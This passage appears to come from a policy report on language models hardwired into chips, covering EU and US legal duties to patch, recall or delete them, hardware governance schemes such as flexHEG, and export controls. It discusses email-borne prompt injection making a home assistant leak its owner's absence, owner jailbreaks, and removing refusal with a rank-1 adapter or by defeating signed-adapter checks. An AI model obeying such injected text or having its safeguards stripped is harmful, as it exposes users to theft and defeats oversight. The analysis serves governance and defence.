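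This gives chip designers a reason to provide some adapter memory in every layer, not only where current research finds a behaviour. It also makes a repair harder to verify than the Pentium workaround. Coe and his colleagues could set out to prove that their check caught every risky divisor because they knew the division method and all the faulty table entries. The developer of a safety patch has no complete list of harmful prompts and must rely on tests that cover only a small part of what users might type.

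## Legal duties to update, recall or delete a model

Intel, Apple and NVIDIA largely decided for themselves how to deal with faults in chips they had already sold. Manufacturers that sell products in Europe are losing some of that freedom. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require them to deal with security flaws for years after a sale, and to recall a product if nothing else works. The AI Act, data protection law and liability rules add further duties. None of these laws mentions weights fixed in silicon, and no court has applied them to such a chip. The dates and duties below are settled law unless marked as interpretation.

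The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the day the amendments took effect, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, lists the new deadlines. With the other laws, the timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
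| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of attacks |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions in the AI Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for defective products |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
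| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A model can become unlawful after its chip is fabricated. The new prohibitions, for example, cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had about four months between the publication of the amendments and the start of the prohibitions. That was enough time to re-spin a chip, if Taalas's two-month figure is right, but not to replace chips already in customers' devices.

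### Security updates for at least five years

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* gives integrated circuits as an example, so a fixed-weight chip counts as a product if its maker sells it separately. The CRA does not cover a chip that a company makes only for its own data centres, because the company never places it on the market. Google could therefore run Gemini on its own fixed-weight chips without any duty under the CRA to update them. But if a device needs an online service to work, the CRA treats the service as part of the device. An example is a phone assistant that runs on the phone maker's own servers.

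From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must:

1. sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities,
2. design it so that security updates can deal with vulnerabilities found later,
3. deal with new vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, throughout a support period,
4. correct, withdraw or recall the product if it no longer meets the requirements.

The support period is at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. The European Union lists microprocessors among the products that often stay in use longer and need longer support. Leading commercial models stay in service for about a year, so a phone with a model fixed in its silicon would need security support long after the developer had moved on to other models.

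Software companies can limit this burden by fixing only the newest version of a program, provided users of older versions can move to it without paying for the new version or for new hardware. Moving to a newer fixed model requires a new chip, so the manufacturer could hardly use this exception. A company that sold a device with a different fixed model every year, each with five years of support, would eventually have to maintain five models at once. Each would have its own adapters, and Arif and colleagues' experiments suggest that successive repairs to the same model can undo one another.

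The rules apply to each unit when it first goes on sale, not to the design, so a company can't use masks it bought in 2026 to make non-compliant chips for the EU market in 2028. Chips on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them later.

An adapter could be such a modification. *AI in every product*, an article by the law firm CMS, treats fine-tuning as a strong sign of one. But the CRA's preamble exempts security updates that lower the risk and leave the product's purpose unchanged, so an adapter that only repairs a flaw should not count. An adapter that lets a translation device control door locks would probably count, and whoever sold the modified device would take on the manufacturer's duties.

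### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

These laws concern cybersecurity, so the duty to repair a model depends on whether its weakness counts as a vulnerability. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A separate EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. Read literally, these definitions cover a model that gives a terrorist useful instructions.

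The AI Act supports a fairly broad reading of the CRA. Its Article 15, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, requires protection against "AI specific vulnerabilities" and includes among these inputs designed to make a model err. A high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, which would make little sense if the CRA ignored attacks through prompts. The AI Act's preamble says the CRA risk assessment for such products should cover adversarial attacks.

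A practical argument against counting every jailbreak as an exploitable vulnerability is that hardly any device with a language model could then be sold. Researchers have found jailbreaks for nearly all language models, and a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the law, however, a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. *FAQs on the CRA* adds that other protections around the flaw matter too, so a jailbreak that a filter reliably stops might not count.

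The definition of an actively exploited vulnerability is more helpful. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the permission of the system's owner. An owner who jailbreaks their own device has given that permission. Applied to four typical cases, the definitions give:

| What happens | Is it a vulnerability? | Does the manufacturer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
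| Text hidden in an email makes the model send the owner's data to criminals | Almost certainly | Yes |
| A visitor talks a hotel's assistant into revealing other guests' bookings | Probably | Probably |
| The owner uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon | Unclear | Probably not |
| The model gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an ordinary question | No, because nobody attacks it | No |

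These answers are interpretations of the law. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's July guidance covers how the Act interacts with other EU legislation, but the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final answer.

The third row matters most for AI safety, but the CRA is weakest there because it mainly protects owners from other people. Automatic updates must be easy to turn off, and a manufacturer is not responsible under the CRA if the owner doesn't install an update. An owner who wants the harmful answers could therefore lawfully keep the unpatched model.

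The fourth row falls under other laws. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to correct or recall dangerous consumer products, and in a recall they must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The new liability rules can also require a manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if it was not negligent. *FAQs on the CRA* explains that these rules contain no duty to update, but that a missing update can make the manufacturer liable. Liability generally lasts for ten years after the sale, twice the minimum support period.

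### When a filter or adapter is enough

The CRA lets manufacturers address a flaw without changing the part that contains it. According to *FAQs on the CRA*, remedies can include workarounds and advice on switching off the affected feature. If the maker of a faulty component doesn't help, the manufacturer can disable the compromised function, write its own patch or replace the component. Filters, system prompts, learned prefixes and adapters should be acceptable in principle, if they reduce the risk enough.

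The best remedy for hidden instructions in emails and web pages may be outside the model. According to CMS, this weakness typically arises when a company connects a commercial model to other software. A firmware update could require the owner's confirmation before an assistant opens a lock or sends a file. This would limit the damage even if the model kept obeying the hidden text, and it would work equally well with fixed weights.

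It is less clear whether a chip with no writable parts could comply. The requirement that updates can deal with vulnerabilities applies "where applicable", and manufacturers can explain in their documentation why a requirement doesn't suit a product. A chip maker might argue that fixed weights make model updates impossible, but it would still have to deal with the risk in another way, for example by selling the chip only for use in closed networks. The duty to handle vulnerabilities after the sale has no such exception. The safest course is therefore to include writable memory for adapters and to let the surrounding software inspect the model's inputs and outputs.

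The manufacturer must also protect programs and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised, so the chip should check a digital signature before it loads an adapter. It must let users reset the product to its original state, but on a fixed-weight device, clearing the adapter memory would restore the unrepaired model. The designer should therefore store security adapters where a reset doesn't erase them.

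If no remedy reduces a serious risk enough, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the product or recall it, which in the CRA means getting it back from users. *FAQs on the CRA* says such cases are expected to be exceptional and mentions hardware in particular. Any replacement would also have to meet the CRA's requirements. Spare parts are exempt only if they are identical to the originals, so a chip with corrected weights would not qualify.

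### Reporting an attack

According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duty already applies, including to devices sold before the law took effect. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A more detailed notification must follow no later than 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of the attack. Once a fix or workaround exists, the manufacturer has 14 days to send its final report.

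The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. That assessment may be difficult for a language model, since a strange answer could come from an attack or from an ordinary error. Good-faith research doesn't trigger the duty to report, so a researcher who publishes a jailbreak doesn't by doing so oblige the manufacturer to report it.

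The deadline for the final report depends on a remedy existing, so a manufacturer of fixed-weight chips that found none would have no deadline for that report, although it would still have to deal with the vulnerability. According to CMS, fines for breaking the CRA can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

### A home assistant with an open model inside

Suppose a German company starts selling a home assistant under its own brand in January 2028. The device reads emails and controls the door lock. Another company supplies the chip and has fixed an open-weight model in it. The model's developer published the weights free of charge under an open-source licence and earns nothing from them. In March 2029, after the German company has sold 100,000 devices, burglars send emails with hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal when its owner will be away.

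The device seller would have to act roughly as follows:

1. It sends the early warning within 24 hours and the notification within 72. It also tells the chip maker about the flaw.
2. It quickly releases firmware that stops the assistant from acting on the contents of emails, and informs the owners.
3. It develops and tests an adapter that makes the model ignore such instructions, alone or with the chip maker.
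4. It sends the final report within 14 days of the first effective measure, which may be the firmware.
5. If the remedies fail and the risk is serious enough, it stops sales and recalls the devices.

New chips would arrive too late to be the immediate response, and they would be expensive. If collecting a device and replacing its chip cost €150, recalling 100,000 devices would cost €15 million, as much as the maximum fixed fine. Intel's replacement offer in 1994 cost far more, but it covered millions of processors.

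The three companies have very different duties:

| Company | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Liability for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Usually none, because it gives the model away | Some duties for general-purpose models, but none to repair the chip | Usually none for free open-source software |
| Chip maker | Updates, reporting and possible recall of the chip | Usually none, unless it sells an AI system under its own name | Possible, for a defective component |
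| Device seller | The same duties for the whole device, including the chip | Corrective action if the device is a high-risk system | Yes, for the whole device |

The CRA places duties directly on whoever markets a product under its own name, in this case the device seller. The first row depends on the licence, because Meta's exemption requires the model to meet the EU's definition of open-source software, which includes full rights to use, change and redistribute it. Llama 3.1's licence contains restrictions, so Meta might not qualify. It is also debatable whether weights are software, since the law defines software as computer code. Once the chip maker has built them into a chip, they are clearly part of a hardware product.

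The device seller therefore needs a contract that obliges the chip maker to help, because the seller may not know enough about the chip to write an adapter itself. If the chip maker went out of business, the seller would still have to support the device until at least 2033.

### Corrective action under the AI Act

The AI Act's strongest duties after a sale apply only to high-risk systems. The home assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a product that used the same chip to rank job applicants normally would. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028.

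Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty is much broader than the CRA's because the rules cover accuracy and the quality of the training data as well as security. If the hiring model gave women systematically lower scores, for example, the provider might have to act even though nobody had attacked it. A national authority that finds a breach can also order corrective action, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. A provider could load an adapter in three weeks but could not make new chips.

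Under the AI Act, a recall can mean taking a system out of service or disabling it, as well as getting it back. If a fixed-weight chip needs regular permission to run, a company could therefore recall it by switching it off remotely, without having to collect it. The customer would lose the use of the product.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new deadlines must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A fixed-weight chip could keep this exemption for as long as it works, but an adapter that substantially changed the chip's behaviour might end it. This could discourage a company from making a large safety improvement to an old system.

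### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick adds that the 2026 amendments expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

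The AI Act doesn't specify how to recall a model whose weights anyone can download. If the Commission asked Meta to withdraw Llama 3.1, Meta could remove the files from its website, but it has no control over the HC1 chips that contain the model. A chip maker that only rounds a model's weights probably doesn't become the model's provider. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation, and rounding takes only a tiny fraction of that.

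The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³

This is about 7% of the threshold. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours. Even at the H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, but by default these duties would not apply to either of the two models with a fully hardwired design.

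### Deleting a model trained on unlawful data

A security flaw only has to be made harmless, but an authority may want a model that breaks data protection law to be deleted. In the EU, national authorities can order companies to erase unlawfully processed personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at Ireland's request.

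The legal consequences depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board concluded that language models can store such data, although Hamburg's authority had argued five months earlier that they don't. The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting people's data out of it, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. Authorities should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model passes this test, unlawful training does not by itself make its later use unlawful under data protection law.

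The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance whether a court or authority has found a breach. A buyer of fixed-weight chips should check before ordering, because a later ruling could make the hardware worthless.

An authority can fine the company, impose a temporary restriction or order it to erase part of the training data. If these measures are not enough, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and authorities may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Retraining alone would not be enough for a company with fixed-weight chips, because the chips would still contain the old model. The company could argue that destroying all its chips would be disproportionate, and the authority could reply that no milder remedy would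 remove the data.

An unlearning adapter like the one Wang and colleagues designed might be a compromise. It only hides the data, but a data centre operator could lock it in place and let users send only text. If nobody could then extract the data by any means reasonably likely to be used, the whole system might pass the Board's test. This interpretation is untested, and it works less well for a chip whose owner can remove the adapter. Reading the weights from the circuit itself is a smaller concern. Shirriff recovered the Pentium's table with a microscope, but copying billions of connections from a modern chip would take a specialised laboratory.

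Once a company has sold the chips, its duties under data protection law are limited. When it erases data, it must tell every recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A business that still uses the chip is responsible for its own processing, and an authority can order it to stop. The law does not apply to private owners who use a device only at home.

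### The FTC's orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and required companies to destroy models because of how they obtained the data:

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos concerned, face data it had collected without consent, and models and algorithms developed with users' data |
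| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and models and algorithms developed with it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | The images, and models and algorithms developed with them |

All three cases ended in settlements, which bind only those companies. No court had to decide whether the FTC can force a company to destroy a model, let alone one fixed in silicon.

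The wording of such an order would cover a fixed-weight chip, because it would extend to any model developed even partly with the unlawful data, and a chip containing the weights is a copy of that model. Adding an adapter would not be enough, since the original weights would remain on the chip. An operator running the model on GPUs would only have to delete files, but an operator of 1,000 fixed-weight chips, at the earlier estimate of $3,000 each, would have to destroy hardware worth up to $3 million, or less if it could reuse the cards and servers.

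The chips are also not the only copies. A company would have to trace the model through the whole manufacturing process:

| Copy of the model | Who usually has it | What destroying it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and layout files | Developer, chip maker and factory | Deleting the files and backups |
| Masks that carry the weights | Factory | Scrapping two masks for the HC1, or 160 for Liu and colleagues' design |
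| Finished wafers and unsold chips | Factory and chip maker | Physical destruction |
| Chips in the company's own servers | The company | Removal and physical destruction |
| Sold chips | Customers | Their cooperation, or a separate order against them |

Half-finished wafers from before the weight layers contain no model, so the factory could still use them for another one.

The law is unsettled for the case in the last row. An order normally binds the company it names, and someone who lawfully bought a chip is not a party to the case. The Rite Aid settlement is the closest precedent, because the company also had to tell third parties that had received the images or models to delete them. A similar order could require a chip maker to ask customers to return the chips for a refund, but customers who found the chips useful might refuse. Switching the chips off remotely would stop customers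 from using the model but leave the weights intact, so the FTC might not accept it as destruction.

A designer could prepare for a duty to delete the model by scrambling the weights before fabrication and storing the key in writable memory. Erasing the key would make the weights unusable, a method already common in storage drives. But the chip would have to unscramble each weight before using it, which takes extra area and energy. A chip with ordinary ROM and separate arithmetic circuits could do this. Liu and colleagues' design has no separate step for unscrambling.

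### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California and New York laws deal mainly with transparency. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an immediate danger to life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the operations in California's threshold, and training gpt-oss-120B took less than a tenth.

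Neither law requires a developer to update, recall or delete a model after selling it, but SB 53 could have this effect indirectly. The developer's framework must describe how it responds to critical incidents, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to repair or withdraw dangerous models would therefore have to do so, including for models it had put into chips.

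An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. The requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a chip that a customer had already bought.

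## Hardware governance proposals and fixed-weight chips

A government can order a company to withdraw a model, but it has little control over a chip that a customer has already bought. Some researchers therefore want AI chips to enforce rules themselves. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a small processor to each GPU that checks what the GPU is doing, can stop it, and accepts new rules later. The paper called this system a flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) expanded the proposal for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

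A fixed-weight chip also limits what its owner can do, but those limits come from the wiring, so they need no enforcement and nobody can change them after fabrication.

### The parts of a flexHEG

The extra processor, called the guarantee processor (or secure processor in the 2024 version), would sit with the GPU and its memory inside a sealed enclosure. It would read the data and instructions going in and out, and use a secret key to sign statements about them. For example, it could certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. Its design would be public, so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers that would run the same program and decide by majority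 vote.

To control the GPU as well as observe it, the guarantee processor needs an interlock, a component that all data must pass through. Suppose the rules limit how much computation may go into one model. Each guarantee processor attaches a receipt to its GPU's intermediate results, recording how many operations went into them. The next guarantee processor adds its own GPU's operations and blocks further work if the total would exceed the limit.

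The processors encrypt and sign the data that GPUs send each other, so that nobody can alter the receipts in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, so protecting all of that traffic would take 67.5 trillion operations per second, or about 3% of the GPU's capacity.

The enclosure protects against physical attacks. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts immediately. For example, drilling through a fine conducting mesh in its walls changes the mesh's electrical resistance, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the secret keys. The circuit could also disable the GPU permanently by applying a high voltage to thousands of tiny one-way switches in the chip. Cooling is difficult because a modern GPU can give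 off more than 1,000 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

New rules arrive as firmware, the guarantee processor's own low-level software. The 2024 design would work roughly like this:

1. The parties that control the rules agree on a new version, and at least k of the n parties sign it.
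2. The GPU's owner installs it, over a network or from a storage device.
3. The guarantee processor rejects the new version if it has too few valid signatures or is older than the installed one.
4. The parties also issue licences, which expire after a period such as three months and name the oldest version still allowed.
5. If the GPU has no valid licence or its firmware is too old, the guarantee processor blocks it.

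If a rule needs three of five signatures, no two parties can impose it, and any three can block it. But three parties could also stop every GPU by refusing to sign licences. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that owners should always be able to return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many GPUs can work together.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, there was a prototype that measured power consumption but no complete system. They estimated that GPUs with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the development of leading models. Changing the firmware of existing GPUs would be faster but less secure.

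### Adding a guarantee processor to a fixed-weight chip

A flexHEG must detect a forbidden computation to stop it, which is sometimes impossible. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes, where the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor also gains an unrestricted GPU, while one who breaks into a fixed-weight chip still has only the model inside it, though perhaps without its safety adapter.

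On the other hand, a flexHEG's rules can be updated in light of new knowledge. If researchers found that a widely used model helped people make weapons, a new rule could, within one licence period, stop GPUs from running it. A fixed-weight chip with no licence check would keep running the model.

A designer could get both benefits by adding a guarantee processor to a fixed-weight chip, where it would handle much less data than on a GPU. A chip that holds a whole language model sends and receives little more than text. At 17,000 tokens per second and four bytes per token, its output is 68 kilobytes per second, about a 13-millionth of the traffic between H100s. Encrypting or recording all of it would add almost no overhead.

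The processor would mainly check that any new adapter has a valid signature and that the chip's licence has not expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the second check offline licensing. The circuits for these checks could be part of the base design that all models share, so a new model would need no extra masks for them.

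With three-month licences, a withdrawn model would stop working within three months, even in a device without an internet connection. But the owner would have to keep obtaining licences, and the device would stop working if nobody issued them any more.

### How fixed weights could help oversight

An inspector who tests a model on a company's GPUs can't be sure that customers get the same model, because the company can load a different file afterwards. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, but the record is reliable only as long as the processors' keys stay secret. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA did not claim its version of this feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

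On a fixed-weight chip, the main weights can't change. An inspector could pick a few chips at random, clear their adapter memory and compare their outputs with a simulation of the model. If the chips use digital arithmetic, the outputs should match exactly.

This test covers only the base model. The inspector would also have to check any adapter and hidden prompt, but these are small, and a short digital fingerprint is enough to show later that they haven't changed.

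A customer who uses the chip over the internet has less assurance than someone who owns it, because the data centre's operator could send some requests to another model on ordinary GPUs. The chip's guarantee would not cover those requests. AMD plans to sell systems that combine both kinds of chip.

The second advantage is that a fixed-weight chip can't train or run a different large model. Training changes the weights and needs calculations that a chip built only to generate text has no circuits for. A smuggled HC1 therefore can't directly help someone build a more powerful model, as a smuggled GPU can.

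A fixed-weight chip could still help train other models indirectly, because developers train some models on text generated by others. An HC1 can generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so 100 of them would need about 100 days to produce as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model the chip runs. But text from such a small model would be of limited use for training a better one.

Fabrication is also a natural point for a government safety review, because each model needs its own masks and few factories can make advanced chips. A government could require test results before a factory accepts an order. *AI baked into silicon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that a company must test a model thoroughly before putting it into millions of chips, but adds that today's tests are far from comprehensive.

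### How they could make oversight harder

The same post compares fixed-weight chips with downloadable models. With either a downloadable model or a chip sold without a licence check, the developer can't see how people use the model, withdraw their access or force them to accept a correction. If the chips run in a data centre, the operator can record and filter requests and switch the chips off.

Chips in consumer products would also be hard to track. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would affect few other products. If manufacturers put language models into phones, toys and kitchen appliances, regulators would have far more chips to track.

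The cheapest chips would hold the weakest models, which limits the danger. *AI baked into silicon* argues that such a model is unlikely to meaningfully help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The paper's greater concern is that someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices and use them to spread disinformation. At the HC1's speed, one chip could write 4.9 million posts of 300 tokens each per day. But a propagandist would be limited by the number of convincing accounts long before the amount of text, and could already do the same with a downloaded model on rented GPUs.

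The adapter memory that makes repairs possible also lets the owner remove the model's safeguards. Even a very small adapter memory would be enough, because a rank-1 adapter on the right matrices can remove the direction that controls refusal.

A chip that accepts only signed adapters would prevent this unless the owner defeated the signature check. According to the post, defeating the check would probably be harder than retraining a downloaded model, but someone with enough resources could do it, and the method would then spread. Leaving out the adapter memory would prevent the attack, but the chip could then no longer be repaired with adapters. Jailbreaks would still be possible, since they need only a prompt.

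### Fixed-weight chips and downloadable weights

| | Closed model on the developer's GPUs | Fixed-weight chip in a data centre | Fixed-weight chip sold to users | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the model? | Only someone who steals the weights | Only someone who steals the weights or chips | Someone who reads the weights from the chip | Anyone |
| Who can change its behaviour? | The developer | The operator, through adapters and prompts | The owner, as far as the chip allows | Anyone with suitable hardware |
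| Can the developer or operator stop its use? | Yes | Yes | Only if it needs a licence | No |
| Can they correct a flaw? | Yes, with new weights | Yes, with an adapter or filter, or new chips | Only if the chip is writable and the owner cooperates | They can publish a new version, but the old one stays in circulation |
| Can the hardware run another large model? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Whether selling a fixed-weight chip strengthens or weakens control depends on how else people could get the model. Anyone can already download Llama 3.1 8B, retrain it and copy it. An HC1 runs the model much faster but gives its owner less freedom to change it. If Llama existed only in such chips, it would be easier to control than it is now.

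For a closed model, by contrast, fixed-weight chips can reduce the developer's control. A developer that now runs its model on its own servers can block a user within minutes. If it sold the same model in a phone chip without a licence check, it could no longer block the people using those chips.

The developer would also risk losing control of the weights. A single laboratory that read them from the circuit could publish them as an ordinary file. A large model would be harder to recover, since it might be spread over 50 different chips. Recovering an open-weight model would be pointless because its weights are already public.

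A tamper-responsive enclosure would protect a fixed-weight chip less well than it would protect a GPU, where it can erase the weights along with the keys. Unless the designer had scrambled the fixed weights, the enclosure would have to destroy the circuits that hold them. Adapters in SRAM are easier to protect because they disappear when the power goes off.

### How export controls would rate the HC1

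The United States restricts exports of AI chips partly according to their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulates that the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and b is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the example of NVIDIA's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

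Taalas has not published M for the HC1, but its speed gives a minimum. Each token takes about one multiply-accumulate per weight:

17,000 × 8.03 billion ≈ 136.5 trillion per second

(The chip only looks up the 0.5 billion weights in the input embedding table, but attention adds about as many multiplications when the text is 2,000 tokens long.) The controls also use performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area, in this case 815 square millimetres:

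| Bits | Minimum TPP | Minimum performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 136.5 × 4 = 1,092 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2 × 136.5 × 8 = 2,184 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2 × 136.5 × 16 = 4,368 | 5.4 |

The HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, but the numbers they multiply probably have at least 8, so the 8-bit row is more realistic than the 4-bit one.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced two categories of controlled chips:

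| Category | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

At 4 or 8 bits, the HC1's minimum TPP is too low for either category, although the 8-bit figure is only 9% below 2,400. At 16 bits, the chip would be in the lower category. Below a TPP of 4,800, the controls apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so they would not cover most fixed-weight chips for phones.

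The official rating could be far higher than these minimums, because it depends on how much all the circuits could compute at once. Taalas measured the speed for a single user, whose tokens occupy only one of the model's 32 layers at a time. If each layer has its own arithmetic circuits, 31 of the 32 sets are idle at any moment. With all of them working, the TPP at 8 bits would be 32 × 2,184, or about 69,900, more than four times that of an H200. If the layers share one set of circuits, the rating could be close to 2,184.

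So the speed test alone can't show whether the chip needs a licence. Taalas's patents also suggest that the chip selects from already computed products, and it is debatable whether that counts as performing multiplications in the legal sense.

### What the 2026 export rules would mean

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some exports to China and Macau. The US government now considers applications individually, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit was written for chips that fetch their weights from DRAM. The HC1 has no HBM, so it should easily meet this limit, although it uses its weights at a rate equivalent to 51,000 gigabytes per second. But the relaxed policy covers only chips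 that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared on 15 January 2026, and Taalas presented the HC1 a month later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added restrictions on data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre would exceed that limit with 758 H200s, or with 172 HC1s if each HC1 has a TPP of 69,900. If each has a TPP of 2,184, HC1s would not count towards the limit, because the rule counts only chips in the controlled categories.

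A new company might not be able to rely on its own calculation. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made factories presume that certain advanced chips belong in category 3A090.a. One way to overcome this presumption was to show that a chip had fewer than about 30 billion transistors, but the HC1 has 53 billion. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer is based. The presumption mainly affects designers without US approval, so it probably matters less to Taalas now that AMD owns the company.

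The November rule also abolished a never-enforced US control on exporting the weights of certain AI models. A model built into a chip is still subject to the rules for hardware, even though the abolished control no longer applies to the same weights as a file.

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, regardless of what the chip can be used for. One aim of the November rule is to stop companies in the countries concerned from training advanced models on US chips. A fixed-weight chip can't be used for training, whatever its TPP. *AI baked into silicon* suggests exporting such chips. A country could buy a million of them with a model adapted to its language and use them for public services without depending on a foreign provider. The seller would know that the chips couldn't run a different model built for military purposes. This would be only a partial safeguard, because a general language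 model can also help with military planning, given the right prompts.

Fixed-weight chips could also free up GPUs for training by taking over routine work. According to the post, China might be able to do this with chips it makes itself, because they don't need the newest manufacturing process. The post gives two reasons why this probably wouldn't change the balance with the United States: new leading models appear about every six months, and the factories could make more flexible chips instead.
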